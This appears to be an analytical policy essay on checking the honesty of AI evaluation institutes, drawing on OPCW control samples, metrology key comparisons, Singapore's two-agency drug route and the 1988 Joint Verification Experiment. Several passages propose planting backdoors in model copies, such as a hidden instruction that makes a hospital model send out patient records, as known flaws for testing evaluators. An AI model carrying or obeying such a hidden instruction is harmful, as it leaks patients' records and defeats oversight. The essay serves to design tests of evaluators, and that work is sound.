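The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its inspectors sometimes need a specialised laboratory to establish what a sample contains, and that laboratory may be in a state with a stake in the result.

Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state's staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch. The state may keep a portion so it can run its own test if it disputes the result. Inspectors analyse the sample on site where they can. Otherwise, the OPCW's director-general chooses the laboratories, and at least two must analyse it. OPCW staff then compile a final report that includes the results and details of the equipment and methods. The inspected state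 can add comments and individual inspectors can attach differing observations, but the report stays confidential.

Laboratories must pass proficiency tests to get on the director-general's list. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a typical test, in which each laboratory has 15 days to identify any suspect compounds in six samples. According to OPCW (2021), a laboratory must normally take a test every year, and its last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B. A laboratory that earned an A on 60% of its tests and a B on the rest would miss that standard about a third of the time. A laboratory that misses the standard receives no more real samples until it regains its status. OPCW (2026) reports that the list for environmental samples had 29 laboratories from 24 states in March 2026.

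These tests measure skill better than honesty. A laboratory knows when it is being tested, so it could do its best work then and still skew a result that mattered to its government. To guard against this, the OPCW can include a control sample, whose contents it already knows, among the real ones.

### The Salisbury samples

In 2018 a control sample became the subject of a diplomatic row. On 4 March someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) records that Britain asked the organisation to identify the chemical from samples its own staff would collect. Britain did not ask it to determine who had used the chemical.

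Four designated laboratories analysed the samples. The OPCW sent its report to Britain on 12 April and, at Britain's request, to every other member. Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had received confidential information from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Lavrov cited a laboratory document dated 27 March. He said the samples contained BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and one of the ingredients for making it. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that he also said NATO countries had held BZ and the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it, which, if true, would mean the evidence pointed away from Moscow.

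The director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the ingredient, known as 3Q, came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared, and had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Two of the designated laboratories had found 3Q and reported it back, and the report included their finding.

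This answer is convincing because a competent laboratory should find the planted chemical. But other states had to take much of it on trust. The OPCW does not show its members the laboratories' full reports, because they could reveal which laboratories did the work. It had also refused Russia's request to name them. Under its contract, Spiez could not confirm or deny anything, an official there says in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

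With very little extra work, the OPCW could have made its answer easier to check. Before sending out the samples, it could have published a digital fingerprint of a file listing the control's contents. Releasing the file when Lavrov spoke would then have let anyone confirm that nobody had invented the 3Q explanation afterwards.

The control also could not catch a laboratory that reported the 3Q faithfully but hid the nerve agent. Only the other three laboratories' results would have exposed the omission. A control detects dishonesty best when it looks like the real sample, because a laboratory then can't suppress a finding in the real sample without risking misreporting the control.

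For AI, a neutral body could send two institutes four copies of the hospital model, one genuine and three with different planted flaws, such as a hidden instruction that makes the model send out patient records. An institute that wanted to protect the genuine copy would have to guess which one it was. It would be right one time in four, and otherwise it would fail to report a flaw that the neutral body knew about.

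With an open-weight model, the institute could tell which copies had been altered by comparing each file with the public download. To prevent this, the neutral body would have to run the copies on its own servers and alter all of them slightly. An unreleased model suits this method better because the institutes have nothing to compare it with, but the developer has to make the altered copies or let someone else make them.

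The larger obstacle is that no neutral body has the power to choose testers and give them an AI model. The OPCW has the equivalent power over chemical samples under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but even there a large state secured an exception. When the US Senate approved the Convention, it insisted that no sample taken on American soil could leave the country for analysis, so both laboratories checking an American sample would be American.

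### Measuring the same object

Exporters need foreign customers to accept their country's measurements. National institutes keep the standards for these measurements, and in 1999 they agreed to recognise each other's certificates. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up the mutual recognition arrangement (MRA), which 38 states and two international organisations signed. By January 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021), published by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) lists a secure technical basis for agreements on trade and regulation as one of the arrangement's aims.

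The arrangement rests on exercises called key comparisons. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement, and one institute, the pilot, writes the protocol. This includes the method for calculating a reference value, the best estimate of the true answer.
2. The pilot registers the comparison in a public database before anyone measures.
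3. The object travels from institute to institute. Each measures it in its own way and reports a value with a full breakdown of the uncertainty. A value without one doesn't count.
4. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks that institute to check its arithmetic, without telling it how far out it is or in which direction. If the institute finds no error, the result stands.
5. The participants see a draft, then the committee, and finally the public. An institute can't withdraw an embarrassing result unless the fault lay elsewhere, for example in the travelling object.

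The fourth step would have suited the Network's 2024 pilot, where the teams knew each other's scores while looking for the mistake. An institute that knows its score is 5 points low will probably stop searching once it has found errors that account for 5 points.

The published result is a deviation from the reference value, with a 95% margin. In a made-up case, four institutes weigh a metal cylinder of about one kilogram. Each has a standard uncertainty of 4 micrograms, their errors are unrelated, and the protocol makes the average the reference value. Because each institute's result is also part of the average, the margin on its deviation is

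2 × 4 × √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 7 micrograms

| Institute | Micrograms above 1 kg | Deviation from the reference (28) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | −6 | ±7 |
| B | 24 | −4 | ±7 |
| C | 26 | −2 | ±7 |
| D | 40 | +12 | ±7 |

Only D deviates by more than its margin. D also raised the reference, since the other three average 24. If the protocol had used the median, the reference would have been 25 and D would have been 15 away from it. This is why the institutes agree on how to calculate the reference before they measure. D may still be the only correct result if the other three share a fault.

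If a result contradicts the accuracy that the institute claims, the regional measurement body has 90 days to present a plan for correcting the problem. If the problem persists after six months, the database publicly greys out the institute's claim. An institute that thinks its result is unrepresentative can ask for another comparison with one other participant.

The system's most impressive feature is its openness. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) notes that participants' names, reports and results are all free to read. But the record is better evidence of competence than of honesty under pressure, because few governments care whether their kilogram is slightly heavy. Many would care whether their leading AI company looks safe.

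### What an AI comparison would publish

In an AI version, several institutes would test one fixed model on the same tasks, each with its own prompts and tools. BIPM's rules similarly let participants use their own methods. The Network's members instead agreed on prompts in advance for their second exercise, which made differences in effort hard to detect.

The uncertainty would have to cover those choices. If repeated runs contributed 1 point, the choice of prompts and tools 2 points, and grading 2 points, the combined standard uncertainty would be √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 points. With three institutes and unrelated errors, the margin on each deviation would be 2 × 3 × √(1 − 1/3), or about 5 points:

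| Institute | Hacking tasks solved | Deviation from the reference (58%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | −3 points | ±5 points |
| B | 57% | −1 point | ±5 points |
| C | 62% | +4 points | ±5 points |

Unlike the margins in the Network's pilot, these include variation from the choice of prompt, so a reader could see that the 7-point gap between A and C is not evidence of bias. Repeating the comparison with models from several countries would show whether an institute's deviation rises when the model comes from its own country.

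An average is a doubtful reference for dangerous skills, though. A weak test set-up can hide a skill but a good one can't create it, so if the grading is sound, C's 62% is probably closest to what the model can do. BIPM explains that when a reference value is inappropriate, metrology institutes publish the differences between pairs of participants' results instead. AI institutes could do the same, or publish how far each one's score falls below the highest. They could also create a true reference by training a model to obey a hidden instruction in, say, 10% of cases, and then checking which institutes measure 10%.

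Speed would be less of a problem for AI institutes than for metrologists, who allow up to 18 months for an object to circulate among the participating institutes. AI institutes can all test identical copies of an open-weight model at the same time, and they wouldn't have to repeat the comparison for every new release. In metrology, a key comparison tests the institutes, and customers then rely on their other certificates. AI institutes could compare their results on last year's open-weight model, and a ministry could use that comparison to judge their reports on this year's closed models. The ministry would have to assume that an institute is just as careful when its results aren't being compared with others'.

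States outside the main group could compare their results with the group's at low cost. Metrologists hold regional comparisons and recommend that at least two institutes take part in both the regional and the main comparison to link them. If a linking institute scored 2 points above the main reference, and a newcomer scored 5 points below that institute in the regional round, the newcomer would be 3 points below the main reference. A group of African institutes could use such a link to show how their results relate to London's or Singapore's without taking part in the larger exercise.

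### Singapore's two-agency route

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) faces a decision much like the health ministry's. It has to approve medicines that foreign companies have developed and foreign agencies have already examined. HSA's *Evaluation Routes* describes three ways to apply, and HSA's *Fees and turnaround time for therapeutic products* gives the target times and the fees, in Singapore dollars:

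| Route | Which new drugs qualify | Target for evaluation | Evaluation fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No agency has approved the drug | 270 working days | $83,100 |
| Abridged | At least one agency has approved it | 180 working days | Up to $11,600 |
| Verification | At least two of HSA's six reference agencies have approved it | 60 working days | Up to $17,100 |

The reference agencies are those of the United States, the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Australia. A drug that two of them have approved could always take the abridged route instead, so the fair measure of the time saved is 120 working days, or about 24 weeks. Every route also begins with a screening of the application, which has a target of 50 working days. HSA's *Mean applicant screening response time* (2025) puts the average for new drugs at 34.5 days between April and September 2025. None of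 these figures includes the time companies take to answer questions.

Besides two approvals, HSA's *Verification evaluation route for new drug application* requires the company to name as its primary reference an agency that approved the drug within the past three years. The company must submit that agency's assessment reports, unredacted and unedited, and declare that the product's quality is identical. HSA excludes drugs, possibly including vaccines, that need a new review because of local diseases or medical practice. It also excludes any drug that a regulator has rejected, or approved only on appeal, for safety or efficacy reasons.

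That last exclusion is a sensible way to handle disagreement, because one rejection outweighs two approvals. The demand for unredacted reports is cleverer still, because HSA gets them from the company, which wants to sell in Singapore, and doesn't have to persuade a foreign government to share its files.

There is little evidence on outcomes. HSA's pages on the route do not compare how often drugs from each route later turn out to be unsafe, so the time saved is much better established than the route's safety.

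Two approvals also provide less evidence than two independent tests, because agencies often judge the same company file, with the same clinical trials in it. Suppose each agency wrongly approves 20% of drugs with a serious hidden risk. If the agencies' mistakes were unrelated, two of them would both approve such a drug 4% of the time. But if half of each agency's mistakes happen because the company's file conceals the risk, both approve it about 11% of the time, and all six approve it at least 10% of the time. AI institutes have a similar problem when a developer gives them all the same early version of a model, as OpenAI did with o1.

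The ministry could copy the rule by refusing to buy a model until two listed institutes had reported on it and the developer had supplied one full report. Developers often have the findings already, since institutes usually share them before release. The institutes would have to let the developer pass the findings on, and the home government would have to leave them unclassified.

Two differences make this harder for AI. Institutes publish findings but don't approve or reject models, so the ministry would have to decide what counts as a pass. Developers can also change a model overnight, while a pill stays the same, so a three-year limit would be far too long for a model. The ministry would also need a promise that the hospitals would get the version the institutes had tested.

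### Measuring each other's explosions

Allies built the arrangements for medicines, but the Joint Verification Experiment involved two states that deeply distrusted each other. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to check the other by recording seismic waves from abroad and calculating the explosive yield from their strength.

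The conversion caused the dispute. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give its general form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The United States had set A and B mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so without a correction Soviet tests looked bigger than they were. The Americans had evidence of this kind of error from 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

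In 1977 a US Air Force review panel accepted that the formula needed correcting, but chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Because the formula is logarithmic, half the correction leaves an error factor equal to the square root of the original. For example, if the formula had overstated yields by a factor of 2.25, the half-correction would still have overstated them by a factor of 1.5, and a legal 120-kiloton test would have been estimated at 180 kilotons. Through most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

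The experts didn't falsify any readings, but their cautious choice about one number worked against the other country. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the bodies that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban, so the article isn't neutral either, but the Alaskan figures don't depend on its position.

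The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with CORRTEX. In this method, technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic readings. Critics replied that seismologists could do about as well if they calibrated the Soviet site and combined several kinds of wave. CORRTEX also had weaknesses, since an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

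On 17 August 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada, and they planned to measure another in September near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each side could use its preferred technique at both sites. The White House said it hoped the experiment would give Soviet officials the information they needed to accept CORRTEX, the technique the United States preferred (Reagan Library, 1988).

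The Nevada result was awkward for the United States because CORRTEX put the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had put it at 140, as planned. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, which was reasonable because a 30% margin of error easily covers the difference. But American officials had allowed much less for uncertainty when judging tests in Kazakhstan.

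The experiment did help settle how the two sides would check each other. In June 1990 they signed new protocols that allowed on-site measurement of tests above 50 kilotons and inspection of those above 35. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification that December, although the end of the Cold War must have made it easier.

It settled less about past Soviet compliance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that better geological knowledge, new methods of analysis and calibration against on-site measurements had lowered American estimates of Soviet yields. The committee could now rule out any major violation, but it could not rule out a few slight ones.

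Other countries learned little from this. The Soviet Union had given the United States the yields of five past tests, but van der Vink and Paine write that the United States refused to release them, even though the Soviet Union had agreed. Two rivals can resolve a dispute between themselves while other countries still have to rely on their word.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be an American and a Chinese evaluator each testing the same two models, one from each country, with observers from both sides present. This would supply the four scores needed to estimate national tilt by subtraction. The evaluators could start with open-weight models, which contain no secrets. For closed models, they could borrow from the 1990 protocols, which let hosts escort visitors and inspect their equipment, and used special devices to limit what that equipment could pick up. Both governments would have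 to want something from the result, as the American and Soviet governments did when ratification depended on it. A relying state would also want a promise, before the tests began, that the results would be published.

### Four conditions compared

Each of these practices depends on some mix of four conditions: identical samples that several laboratories can examine, a reference value to compare their results with, access that no single state controls, and a duty to report.

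| Practice | Identical sample | Reference value | Access outside one state's control | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW laboratories | Yes | Only for control samples | Mostly, by treaty | Yes, to the OPCW |
| Key comparisons | Yes, one object in turn | Yes, in most cases | Yes | Yes, to the public |
| Singapore's medicines route | Same product, often the same file | No | Mostly, since companies choose where to apply | Yes, the company to HSA |
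| Joint Verification Experiment | Same explosion | Only the host's planned yield | No, each state controlled its own site | Only to each other |
| AI, open-weight models | Yes, perfect copies | Not yet | Yes, after release | Rarely |
| AI, closed models | Only if the developer gives everyone the same version | Not yet | No | Rarely |

Open-weight models already meet the two conditions that other fields found difficult to meet, since testers don't have to carry a reference weight through customs or negotiate entry to a test site. The institutes could meet the remaining conditions themselves by building a model with planted flaws and promising to publish every result under the name of the institute that produced it. The US centre currently has the clearest duty to report, but that duty covers only Chinese models, so it could make the public record more lopsided.

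Better methods would not give the institutes access to closed models. A developer could freeze one version for all of them and plant flaws in it, since OpenAI already prepares special versions with the safeguards off. But one government can still ask the developer to stop, as the White House did in September 2026.

None of the four fields solved the problem of access by technical means. The OPCW relies on a treaty, and the Soviet Union could offer access to its own test site in exchange for access to the one in Nevada. A country with no leading AI developer has nothing equivalent to offer. Its position is closer to that of Singapore, whose regulator can insist on seeing a company's files because the company wants to sell there. Such a country has some leverage over a model the developer hopes to export, but none over a model that isn't offered abroad, such as Mythos 5.1.
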